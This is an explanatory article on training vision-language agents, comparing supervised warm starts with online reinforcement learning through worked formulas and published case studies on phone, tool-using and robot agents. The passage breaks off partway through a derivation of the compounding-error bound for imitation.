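# Supervised warm starts before online reinforcement learning for vision-language agents

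## What is a vision-language agent, and what are its two training stages?

A vision-language agent is a model that takes images and text as input and chooses actions, step by step, to complete a task. The images may be screenshots of a phone or frames from a robot's camera, and the text usually includes a person's instruction. Developers commonly train such agents in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are recordings of a person, a scripted planner or a stronger model carrying out tasks. In the second, online reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks itself, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts towards behaviour that scored well. Researchers call an SFT stage a warm start when it is meant to prepare the model for RL.

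Both stages train an existing model, usually a general vision-language model that can already describe pictures and read the text in them. SFT and RL adjust the same parameters, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. They differ in where the training examples come from and what counts as a good output.

### A calendar entry, step by step

*MobileRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of phone agents, gives the example instruction "open the calendar and add an event for tomorrow at 3 pm". The phone starts on its home screen. Software around the model takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the instruction and, in this system, a structured list of the elements on the screen. The model then writes text, typically some reasoning followed by an action in a fixed format. Here the reasoning might be that the calendar has to be open first, and the action would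 be to launch the calendar app. A small program called a parser finds the action in the text, and the software carries it out on the phone. The calendar opens, the software takes another screenshot, and the loop starts again.

The next action might be a tap on the plus button, which opens a form. The agent taps the date field, finds today's date on the screen and picks tomorrow's. It then taps the time field, sets the hour to 3, chooses PM and taps Save. It gets a new screenshot after every action. When it is done, it outputs a special action, Finish. A checker runs only at the end, to test whether the calendar now has an event on the right day at 3 pm. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. The checker can be a program that inspects the phone or a second vision-language model that judges the attempt, and Xu and colleagues use both. The attempt also ends if the agent reaches a fixed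 limit on the number of steps.

An agent that does everything right except for choosing AM gets the same 0 as an agent that never finds the calendar.

A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt, and a rollout is a trajectory that the current model produces during RL. The policy is the agent viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For the phone agent of Xu and colleagues, a situation is the current screen plus the instruction, and the possible actions are tap, swipe, type, long press, launch an app, go home, go back, wait and finish. The input to many other agents also includes a record of earlier steps.

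Converting a model's text into an action can fail. In *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on card games and simulated household tasks. Their prompt describes the task, lists the legal actions and asks for an answer with separate fields for thoughts and the action. If the parser finds no legal action in the answer, the system picks one at random, so a model that cannot keep to the format acts randomly even when its reasoning is sensible.

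The model also sees nothing that happens between two screenshots. A central complaint of Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) is that such agents cannot react at the speed many interfaces are designed for. The company has a commercial interest in this complaint because it is developing a separate fast controller for clicks and movements, but the gap between screenshots follows directly from how the loop works.

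### Screens, visual tools and robots

Phone agents, browser agents and desktop agents all operate graphical interfaces. A second family of agents uses tools to work on images. For example, an agent asked to read the number on a distant door in a photograph can call a tool that crops and enlarges part of the picture. The enlarged crop becomes the agent's next observation, and the agent may then call another tool or answer. The reward usually depends on the final answer.

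The remaining family is robot policies, which researchers call vision-language-action models. The input is a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", and the output is a movement command, such as a small displacement of the gripper. Some of these models output movements as tokens, the units language models use for text, so the formulas below apply to them directly. Others output continuous numbers, and for some of these the probability of a given movement is much harder to calculate.

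The families also differ in how hard it is to run an attempt. Cropping a picture takes a fraction of a second. A phone task needs a running emulator for many steps, which is why Xu and colleagues built a system that can run more than 1,000 phone environments at once. A physical robot is slow, needs someone to reset the scene, and can break things, so much robot RL happens in simulators. Many of the best controlled experiments on the two stages concern text-only agents, single clicks or simulated robots. Given these differences, their findings are a reason to expect the same effects in a phone agent, but don't establish them.

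### Supervised fine-tuning, token by token

A vision-language model writes its output one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the image, the text input and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. The SFT loss is that sum with the sign reversed:

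$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid o, x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $o$ the image and $x$ the text input. The demonstrated output has $n$ tokens, where $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $y_{<i}$ denotes the tokens before it. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the average of this loss over many demonstrated steps.

Suppose the calendar form is open and the demonstrated action consists of three tokens, "Tap", "time" and "field". The model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their losses, using natural logarithms, are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.693, for a total of 1.02. The third token contributes most to the total, and the update acts most strongly on it. If its probability rises to 0.7, its loss falls to 0.357. Probabilities at one position add up to 1, so the combined probability of the other tokens at that position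 falls by 0.2.

The loss depends only on the probability of the demonstrated token. If the demonstrator tapped at horizontal position 540 and the model favours 541, both taps would hit the same button, but the loss penalises 541 as much as a position at the far edge of the screen. The earlier tokens and the current screen also come from the recording, so the model doesn't see the results of its own mistakes during SFT. It encounters a badly filled-in form, for example, only if a demonstration includes one.

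Reasoning text adds a complication because it is long and people can phrase the same thought in many ways. Zhai and colleagues measured the average log-probability of their model's thoughts and actions over 1,000 samples per task. In ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, the average was −20.3 for the thoughts and −0.4 for the action. In blackjack, the figures were −2.2 and 0.0. The action was therefore nearly determined once the model had written its thoughts. In RL, they multiplied the thoughts' log-probability by a factor between 0.2 and 0.5 to keep it from outweighing the action's, and factors close to 0 or 1 made performance worse. The same imbalance is likely in SFT on demonstrations with long reasoning. Most of the loss would then come from the wording of the thoughts, so it could fall without the agent choosing the right actions more often.

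### Reinforcement learning from scored attempts

RL replaces the demonstrated output with a score. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories $\tau$, $R(\tau)$ is the reward for a trajectory, and $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that it comes about when the policy attempts a task drawn at random from the training tasks. With rewards of 0 and 1, $J$ is just the agent's success rate. No demonstration appears in the formula. Any route to a correct calendar entry counts as much as any other, including routes that no demonstrator took.

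Training has to find out which changes in $\theta$ would raise $J$, and it cannot do this by differentiating through the phone. A standard identity gets around the problem:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, c)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the screen at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent takes there, $c$ is the instruction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the policy's own trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities with which the policy chose its actions and the probabilities with which the phone responded as it did. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the phone's part drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on $\theta$. Computing the gradient therefore requires only the reward and the log-probabilities of the actions, both of which are available.

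Those log-probabilities also appear in the SFT loss. SFT raises the log-probability of every demonstrated output with equal weight, while RL raises or lowers the log-probability of the model's own outputs, with a weight that depends on how the attempt turned out.

Raw rewards of 0 and 1 make poor weights, since a failure then has no effect at all and a success on an easy task counts as much as a success on a hard one. RL methods therefore use an advantage, which measures how much better an attempt went than some baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for language models, takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. The policy tries the task $G$ times, and rollout $i$ receives the advantage

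$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for rollout $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If the agent tries the calendar task eight times and succeeds twice, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. (Some code divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance, which gives 1.62 and −0.54.) With only one success in eight, that success would get 2.65 and each failure −0.38, so a rarer success has more influence on the update. If all eight attempts end the same way, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. GRPO therefore depends on informative groups,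 meaning groups whose rewards differ.

In this basic form, every step of a rollout receives the same advantage. Suppose one of the six failures was the attempt that went wrong only at AM. Its correct steps, such as opening the calendar and choosing the right day, get −0.58, the same as the mistake. The two successful rollouts contain similar correct steps at +1.73, so over many groups the useful steps should have a higher average advantage than the mistakes. But the signal about any single tap is noisy, and gets noisier as tasks get longer.

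GRPO puts the advantages into a loss that limits how far a single batch of rollouts can move the policy. Step $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes the term

$$g_{i,t} = \begin{cases}\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i & \text{if the advantage is positive}\\ \max(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i & \text{if it is negative}\end{cases}$$

The loss is the negative of the average of these terms, taken over the steps of each rollout and then over the $G$ rollouts. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the policy's current probability of an action divided by its probability when the rollout took place. The two probabilities can differ because training often makes several updates from one batch. Researchers call the limits on this ratio clipping. With $\epsilon$ = 0.2, if an action had probability 0.50 during a successful rollout, its term stops raising that probability once it reaches 0.60. If the rollout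 failed, the term stops lowering the probability once it reaches 0.40. In practice, the ratio applies to each token.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO descends, uses the same clipping with a different baseline. It trains the policy alongside a value estimate, which predicts from each screen how much reward is still to come. A good estimate drops when the agent chooses AM, so PPO penalizes that step instead of the whole attempt. But the value estimate often requires training another large network, and a poor estimate gives misleading advantages. GRPO avoids this by running each task several times, which is also resource-intensive when every attempt occupies a phone emulator.

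### Entropy and KL divergence

Much of the later discussion turns on two measurements of a policy. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different outputs:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one policy has moved from another, the reference:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

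This hypothetical example covers only the agent's choice between PM and AM. The starting checkpoint, the saved model from which RL begins, gives PM a probability of 0.9 and AM 0.1. The three policies below are that checkpoint and two that RL might produce from it.

| Policy | PM | AM | Entropy | KL divergence from the starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0 |
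| Sharper preference for PM | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| Reversed preference | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.325 | 1.758 |

Entropy for two actions is highest, at 0.693, when they are equally likely. The reversed policy has exactly the same entropy as the checkpoint, because entropy depends on how probability is spread across the actions, regardless of which one is more likely. KL divergence does reflect the reversal, and is about 25 times as large for the reversed policy as for the sharper one.

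RL training often includes a KL penalty, which adds a term $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$ to the loss, where $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the starting checkpoint. Xu and colleagues add such a term to keep the model from drifting too far. As the table shows, the penalty is small when RL strengthens a preference the checkpoint already had and large when RL overturns one. It also does little to stop a policy from narrowing. The sharper policy has lost more than four fifths of its entropy at a KL divergence of 0.071, and its chance of choosing AM at least once in eight tries has fallen from 57% to about 8%. That is a serious loss on a task where AM is correct, since RL can only reinforce what the policy tries.

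Real agents choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so researchers usually report both quantities as averages per token.

### Online reinforcement learning and training on fixed steps

Many papers on interface agents use the term RL for training that involves no live phone or computer. The training set contains single recorded steps, each with a screenshot, an instruction and the demonstrator's action. The model generates several answers for each screenshot, and a rule scores each answer, for example by checking whether the action has the right type and the click lands inside the right box. GRPO then turns the scores into advantages as described above.

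This differs from SFT because the model learns from its own answers, and any click inside the box earns full reward. It also differs from online RL because the screens are fixed. If the recorded screen shows the choice between AM and PM, a model that picks AM scores 0, and training moves on to another recorded screen. The model never reaches the saved 3 am event, where it could notice and fix the mistake. The rule can also give good actions no reward. If the demonstrator tapped the plus button, a model that starts typing the whole event into a quick-entry box scores 0, even if typing would have finished the task sooner.

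In online RL, the current policy acts in a live or simulated environment, its actions determine what it sees next, and the reward reflects how the attempt went. Xu and colleagues consider datasets of single labelled steps insufficient for training agents that must plan over many steps, though training on these fixed steps needs no emulators. The two approaches differ little for one-step tasks such as grounding, which means finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to.

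### Names for the first stage

"Warm start", "warm-up" and "cold-start SFT" usually mean the same thing: supervised training on demonstrations before RL. "Cold start" refers to the problem that this training addresses, which is starting RL on a model that hasn't learned from demonstrations. Xu and colleagues describe their SFT stages as a warm-up. The term is also common outside work on agents. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection of Hateful* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses "SFT warm-up" for the stage before GRPO in a system that classifies memes.

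A few papers use "cold start" for RL with no SFT stage, so it is safest to check for any training on demonstrations before the first rollout. Even then, "no SFT" describes only the training done for the paper. The general vision-language model it started from may already have been trained on recordings of people using phones and computers.

### Computer-use performance at the end of 2026

The best agents now do short office tasks almost without error. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all score 98% on 52 Excel, Word and PowerPoint tasks, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Agents do worse on longer tasks. The OSWorld 2.0 benchmark has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Claude Fable 5.1 fully completes 41.7% of them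 on the September leaderboard in AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), up from a best result of 20.6% that Steelman Labs cited in July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that model, but this figure may not be comparable because the benchmark also has a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks.

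## Why begin with demonstrations, and when can they be skipped?

An agent that fails every attempt at a task gives RL nothing to reinforce. SFT avoids this problem because it raises the probability of the demonstrated actions even if the model would never have tried them. This is the main reason for putting SFT first, but it is weaker for a model that can already do some of the tasks. In several experiments on such models, RL without a warm start produced a better agent than RL with one.

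### How often a group is informative

Suppose the agent solves a task with probability $p$ and GRPO runs $G$ independent rollouts. The chance that all of them succeed is $p^G$, and the chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^G$. In every other case the rewards differ, so a group is informative with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, this is about 8% at $p$ = 0.01, 57% at 0.1, 99% at 0.5 and 8% again at 0.99. The formula gives the same value for very hard and very easy tasks, but an agent has far more left to learn from a task it completes 1% of the time than from one it completes 99% of the time.

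Running more rollouts per task has limited benefit. At a success rate of $p$ = 0.01, a group of 64 is informative 47% of the time but takes eight times as many rollouts as a group of eight. The agent still needs an average of 100 rollouts for each success. If $p$ is exactly zero, a group of any size will contain no successes.

Demonstrations also give a much larger gradient than RL when the right token is unlikely. Suppose the model chooses a single token, and RL gives a reward of 1 for the right token and 0 for any other. The model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. If the right token has probability $p$, a demonstration gives a gradient of $1-p$ on its logit. The average gradient from one RL attempt is only $p(1-p)$, because the model has to try the token before it can earn the reward. At $p = 0.001$, the demonstration's gradient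 is 1,000 times as large. GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes, but this helps only once an attempt has succeeded.

### Errors over ten steps

Even an agent that usually chooses well can have a success rate near zero on long tasks. If a task takes ten steps that must all be right, and the agent gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the task in $0.7^{10}$ of its attempts, or about 3%. At 90% per step, it completes about 35%.

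| Accuracy per step | Success over ten steps | Informative groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 20% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 60% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 97% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 55% |

A warm start therefore doesn't have to produce a good agent. Raising per-step success from 70% to 90% still leaves the agent failing ten-step tasks about two thirds of the time, but nearly every group of attempts now contains both successes and failures, which gives RL a training signal. Thirty-step tasks need a higher per-step rate, since 90% gives an overall success rate of only 4%.

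The table assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the task fail. Real agents can notice a wrong tap and go back, and their errors tend to cluster, for instance when the agent misreads the instruction. Both make success more likely than the table suggests for the same average accuracy. The figures show how fast success falls as tasks get longer, but they shouldn't be used to predict a particular agent's success rate.

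### Slow environments and unparsable output

Needing a hundred attempts per success may be tolerable when each attempt takes a second, but it is harder to accept when each takes minutes. *EmbodyAgent* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that controls a simulated robot arm by writing Python programs. After SFT, its successful attempts took a median of 117 seconds. At that speed, an agent with a 1% success rate would need more than three hours of running time per success. At 8.4%, the success rate at the start of *EmbodyAgent*'s RL stage, it would need about 23 minutes. Both figures are probably underestimates, since failed attempts are likely to take longer. Running attempts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing. *ARPO* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which trained desktop agents, ran 256 virtual machines at once because operating system delays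 slow every attempt.

The agent must also write its actions in a format that the software can read, which adds another way to fail at every step. Zhai and colleagues' system replaced an unreadable action with a random one, but in EmbodyAgent a badly formatted turn ends the attempt. *AdaReasoner* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that call visual tools and multiplies the format scores of all turns together, so one malformed turn cancels the reward for the entire attempt. If 80% of an agent's turns are well formed, a five-turn attempt has only a 33% chance of being well formed throughout, and wrong decisions reduce the chance of success further.

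RL can teach the output format without demonstrations if the reward distinguishes readable from unreadable output and the model produces some of each. Lu and colleagues give a penalty of −1 for output that the parser can't read, so eight failed attempts still receive different rewards if only some of them were readable. This teaches the agent to produce valid actions, but it still has to find useful ones.

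### A robot agent that started from zero

A model can start out unable to solve any of its tasks. Dai and colleagues began with Qwen3.5-9B, a general vision-language model with 9 billion parameters. At each turn, it had to write a short explanation and then a program that could request camera images or move the gripper. They tested it on 100 held-out starting positions, ten for each of ten tasks that involve moving objects. Every attempt failed because it ended in output that broke the required format.

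Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 1,475 turns from 100 successful attempts by a stronger model then raised the model's score to 14 out of 100, so it had taught some of the task. It had also largely fixed the format, since only five of the 86 failures ended in a Python error. Most of the failures were now valid programs that ran out of simulator steps. After 64 rounds of RL, the score was 84.

The informative-group formula helps to explain why a checkpoint this weak was good enough. During RL the policy samples its tokens at random instead of always taking the likeliest one, and at the start 8.4% of its rollouts succeeded. If every task had that success rate, half of all groups of eight would be informative. Dai and colleagues discard groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, and keep sampling until they have 32 informative groups or have tried 160. At 8.4% they would need about 64 groups.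 At 1% they would hit the limit with about 12 informative groups, and a model that never succeeds would give them none. (Success rates differed between tasks, which lowers the real share somewhat.)

Three tasks scored 0 out of 10 after SFT, but RL raised them to 4, 9 and 9. A true success rate of 8.4% would produce ten straight failures 42% of the time, so scoring zero in a small test doesn't prove that RL will have no successes to learn from. The agent could also apply what it had learned on the other tasks, which involve much the same movements.

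Dai and colleagues call the SFT stage essential, but they report no RL run from the untrained model and leave experiments that isolate each stage to future work. A different prompt, or software that forces the output into the right format, might have produced a few successes without demonstrations. The final figure is also somewhat generous, because it comes from a single training run and uses the checkpoint that scored best on the test positions.

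### When RL teaches an agent to avoid its tools

Informative groups can also push an agent in the wrong direction. In *ImagineAgent*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that lists who is doing what with which object in a photograph. It can crop the image, look up descriptions of actions and scenes, or have a generative model draw the scene from another viewpoint. They first tried RL without SFT, but the agent called its tools less and less often during training, so they added an SFT stage on about 6,000 examples of reasoning with tools.

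Yuan and colleagues suspect that the tools' output looked too different from the images in the model's original training data. GRPO would train a model with this weakness to avoid the tools. Suppose four of eight rollouts answer directly and three succeed, while the other four call a tool and only one succeeds, because the model can't yet use the result well. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The direct answers average +0.5 and the tool calls −0.5. The update therefore makes tool calls rarer, and the agent gets fewer chances to improve at them. Demonstrations of competent tool use could make tool calls more successful than direct answers before RL begins.

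The evidence from ImagineAgent is thin, since Yuan and colleagues describe the decline as a preliminary finding and give no figures for it. The reward can also cause this decline. In *VisionThink*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model that first sees a reduced image, with a quarter of the usual visual tokens, and can request the full version. When they deducted 0.1 from correct answers that used the full image, the model stopped requesting it, because it could sometimes guess the answer from the reduced one. Without the deduction, it requested the full image every time.

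They solved this without a warm start by changing the reward. For each question, they calculate what share of the correct answers came from rollouts that used only the small image. If that share is below 20%, they penalize direct answers; otherwise, they penalize requests. Song and colleagues' AdaReasoner instead gives partial credit for well-made tool calls when the final answer is wrong. A decline in tool use is therefore a reason to check the reward before collecting demonstrations.

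### More stable training without a higher score

A warm start can also make training less likely to break down. The best comparison on this point uses a text-only agent. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes FactAgent, which searches a copy of Wikipedia, records facts and then answers the question. It writes every action in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RL, both directly and after SFT on 600 demonstrations.

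RL without a warm start occasionally collapsed, and the agent then produced garbled JSON that the software couldn't execute. This never happened after a warm start. But the warm start didn't improve the final result. Averaged over seven sets of questions, 49.5% of the warm-started agent's answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 51.2% for the agent trained by RL alone. SFT had lowered the score slightly before RL began, from 34.9% to 32.3%.

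The source of the demonstrations probably explains much of this. They were the model's own attempts, filtered for correct answers and valid format, so training on them makes its good behaviour more consistent but teaches it no new skills. EmbodyAgent's demonstrations, by contrast, came from a stronger model that could do tasks its student could not.

Whether the extra stability justifies a loss of 1.7 points depends on how often direct RL collapses, which the researchers don't report. One RL run took about 32 hours on eight GPUs, so even a modest risk of losing a run might be worth avoiding. Saving checkpoints regularly would also reduce the amount of training lost in a collapse.

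A warm start also doesn't rule out a later breakdown. EmbodyAgent had a warm start, but from round 24 to round 32 of RL, between 63 and 69 of its 100 test attempts hit errors when a program executed. Success fell from 40 to 34 over this period. The error messages stayed in the agent's history and influenced its next programs. When an attempt succeeded despite repeated errors, GRPO reinforced all its programs, including the faulty ones. By round 64, the errors had dropped to 14 per 100. Dai and colleagues credit a small penalty for each error and several restrictions on sampling, but all of these had been in place since the first round, so it isn't clear what ended the breakdown.

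### Tasks where a warm start lowered the score

For each type of task, Song and colleagues compared four versions of the same models: the original, one with only a warm start, one with only RL, and one with both. The planning task is to find a safe path across a map or check a given path. The jigsaw task is to identify the missing piece of a picture. GUIChat and WebMMU contain questions about screenshots of interfaces and web pages. All figures are percentages.

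| Task | Model size | Original | Warm start only | RL only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 3B | 26.7 | 51.1 | 35.1 | 94.7 |
| Planning | 7B | 28.1 | 64.9 | 73.2 | 97.6 |
| Jigsaw | 3B | 39.8 | 66.0 | 43.0 | 94.8 |
| Jigsaw | 7B | 45.7 | 84.2 | 72.3 | 96.6 |
| GUIChat | 3B | 45.1 | 45.3 | 89.6 | 85.5 |
| GUIChat | 7B | 59.5 | 61.9 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| WebMMU | 3B | 55.9 | 44.7 | 72.2 | 81.7 |
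| WebMMU | 7B | 67.5 | 64.6 | 88.6 | 82.3 |

The warm start greatly improved results on planning and jigsaws, especially for the 3B model, which gained little from RL alone. RL alone was better for both models on GUIChat, but only for the 7B model on WebMMU. The 3B model did better on WebMMU with the warm start, even though SFT cut its score by 11 points before RL began, so the score straight after SFT was a poor predictor of the final result.

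Starting success can't fully explain this pattern. The original 3B model got 40% of the jigsaws and 45% of the GUIChat questions right, yet RL alone added 3 points on jigsaws and 44 on GUIChat. An average of 40% can come from a mixture of questions that the model always gets right and questions that it never does. Some successes are probably also lucky guesses, for instance when the question is whether a path is safe. Guesses make the rewards within a group differ, so the group counts as informative under the formula, but those differences are a poor guide to which behaviour to reinforce. The interface questions mostly require the agent to find and read the right part of the screen, which a general vision-language model can already do to some extent. Planning and jigsaws require a sequence of tool calls that the untrained model may almost never produce.

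The planning result shows that demonstrations don't have to cover every tool an agent will use. The 7B model reached 97.6% with A*, a tool that calculates the shortest path. A* appeared in none of the demonstrations and became available only during RL. Without it, the two-stage agent scored 67.3%, barely above the 64.9% from the warm start alone. An agent that had learned to call other tools could learn through trial and error that A* was useful.

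Demonstrations can also be too narrow. In another experiment, Song and colleagues used only jigsaws for the warm start, then ran RL on jigsaws, planning and interface questions together. At test time they changed the names and descriptions of the tools. With the same RL stage, the 7B model scored 30.7% on planning without a warm start and 28.0% with one. The warm start lowered the result on five of six benchmarks, including jigsaws. When the researchers replaced the tool names in the demonstrations with random strings and reworded the descriptions, the planning score after the same RL stage rose to 47.3%. The agent had apparently learned to rely on particular names from the ordinary demonstrations.

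Yang and colleagues found that SFT before RL can hurt performance outside the skill it is meant to teach. For VisionThink, they compared direct RL with RL after SFT on either 2,000 or 8,000 examples, in which GPT-4o simulated the reasoning and the requests for full images. The largest effect was on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, where the original 7B model scored 68.6%. SFT on 2,000 examples cut this to 47.2%, and SFT on 8,000 cut it to 36.5%. RL then raised the two models' scores only to 52.8% and 55.8%, while direct RL gave 67.1%. Direct RL also did better on charts, documents and most of the other benchmarks, usually by smaller margins. The one exception was a test for imaginary objects, where the model trained on 2,000 examples led by 0.2 points.

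Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to their demonstrations being less varied than the data that Qwen, the model's developer, had used. That seems plausible, and it limits what the experiment can show about warm starts in general, because a larger or broader set of demonstrations might have done no harm.

Direct RL succeeded in VisionThink only with the right prompt. The original model tended to answer at once, so Yang and colleagues needed wording that would get it to request the full image at least sometimes. Of the three prompts they tried, Qwen's official agent prompt worked, while the two they wrote themselves led to models that never requested the image. They suspect that Qwen's developers had already trained the model with the official prompt. If so, VisionThink could skip its own warm start because the developers had already provided one.

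### What "RL only" agents start from

Lu and colleagues trained ARPO, an agent that operates computers, with RL without a supervised warm start. But they started from the 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS-1.5, a model for operating interfaces that had already been trained on large amounts of web and desktop data. Before any further training, it solved 23.5% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, so it could already use the action format and complete some tasks from start to finish.

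Even this model needed help with exploration. Lu and colleagues ran it 16 times on every OSWorld task and kept the 128 tasks that it solved at least once. A task with a 10% success rate has an 81% chance of passing such a filter, while one with a 1% success rate has only a 15% chance. They also stored successful attempts during training, and whenever all eight rollouts of a task failed, they replaced one with a stored success to ensure that the rewards differed. A stored success serves much the same purpose as a demonstration, except that an earlier version of the agent produced it.

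The OSWorld score rose to 26.0% with ordinary GRPO and to 29.9% with the stored successes. These scores include the tasks used for training, and Lu and colleagues found that RL hardly helped on tasks outside that set. ARPO therefore shows that RL can improve an agent that has already learned from interface data, but not whether RL would have worked on a model without such data.

NVIDIA's recipe is harder to classify. In a tutorial of 30 November, NVIDIA (2026) adapts its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL model to a customer-support task in a web browser, where the agent has to find a customer's record and submit a form with the right details. The listed steps are to build the environment, collect attempts and train on their rewards with GRPO, without a demonstration stage. Success on 20 held-out tasks rose from 50% to 85%. The trained model solved every task that the original had solved, plus seven more.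 If training had made no difference, the chance of all seven changes going in the same direction would be 1 in 64.

A starting success rate of 50% is ideal for GRPO, and in NVIDIA's example of a failure, the original model came close to succeeding. It found the right customer and entered the details correctly but saved the request with normal priority instead of urgent. The model had therefore already learned to operate a browser, though the tutorial's account of the training doesn't make clear where. NVIDIA's release post (2026) presents the model as a basis for specialized agents. Among earlier models in the family, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) came with SFT datasets and RL environments for a broad range of agent skills, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports leading results in computer use. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL therefore likely had supervised training on agent data too,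 but this is an inference from related models.

To find out whether an agent can do without demonstrations entirely, researchers would need a starting model whose training data they know in full.

### When a warm start is needed, optional or harmful

A warm start is needed when the starting model succeeds so rarely that the available budget won't produce enough informative groups. Long tasks, slow environments and strict output formats make this more likely. Simpler remedies are worth trying first, such as a better prompt, resampling of malformed output, easier training tasks or partial credit. Demonstrations may also be necessary when the agent has to learn a behavior that initially does worse than a shortcut, as with tool use in ImagineAgent. A decent success rate is then misleading because the successes come from the shortcut.

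A warm start is optional if the model already writes valid actions and solves a fair share of the tasks. NVIDIA's browser agent is the clearest example. Some SFT may still be worthwhile to guard against collapse, and FactAgent suggests that a few hundred of the model's own successful attempts can be enough. Training on these attempts is unlikely to raise the final score.

Demonstrations are most likely to harm a model when they are narrower than its earlier training. VisionThink lost general skills after training on a few thousand synthetic examples, and RL only partly restored those skills. AdaReasoner's jigsaw demonstrations made the agent dependent on tool names that later changed. In both cases the model could already produce useful behaviour without the demonstrations, so training on them could weaken abilities it already had.

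These direct comparisons come from agents that use visual tools or search text, where attempts are short and need little compute. None of them tests a phone or desktop agent over dozens of steps. Errors compound over that many steps, so the case for demonstrations is stronger there, at least for a general model that hasn't been trained to operate interfaces. For a model that has, a few attempts at each task will show whether it succeeds often enough for RL to improve it.

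## What does online reinforcement learning add to imitation?

Demonstrations mostly show tasks going well, so an agent that only imitates them learns little about what to do after a mistake. Online RL can teach this because the agent trains in the situations its own actions lead to. In most direct comparisons, RL after an SFT stage also copes better with unfamiliar conditions than SFT alone. Researchers disagree about how much of that advantage comes from RL itself and how much from poor demonstrations.

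### Compounding error

Suppose the phone agent is adding its calendar event and opens the alarm clock by accident. If no demonstrator made this mistake, the agent has no example of how to get back, so its next action is also likely to be wrong. That action may lead to an even less familiar screen. Researchers call this compounding error.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell derived a limit on how much reward an imitator can lose this way. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states it as

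$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \lesssim \min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator, $\hat{\pi}$ is the imitator, and $J$ is the expected total reward over the task's $H$ steps, each of which can earn up to 1. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that the imitator picks a different action from the demonstrator in a situation the demonstrator would reach. $\lesssim$ means the bound omits constant factors.

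The square comes from what happens after the first error. The probability that this error occurs at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. In the worst case the agent is lost from then on and forfeits the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. With 20 steps and an error rate of 2%, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%, and the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{20} 0.02 \times 0.98^{\,t-1} \times (21-t) \approx 3.7$$

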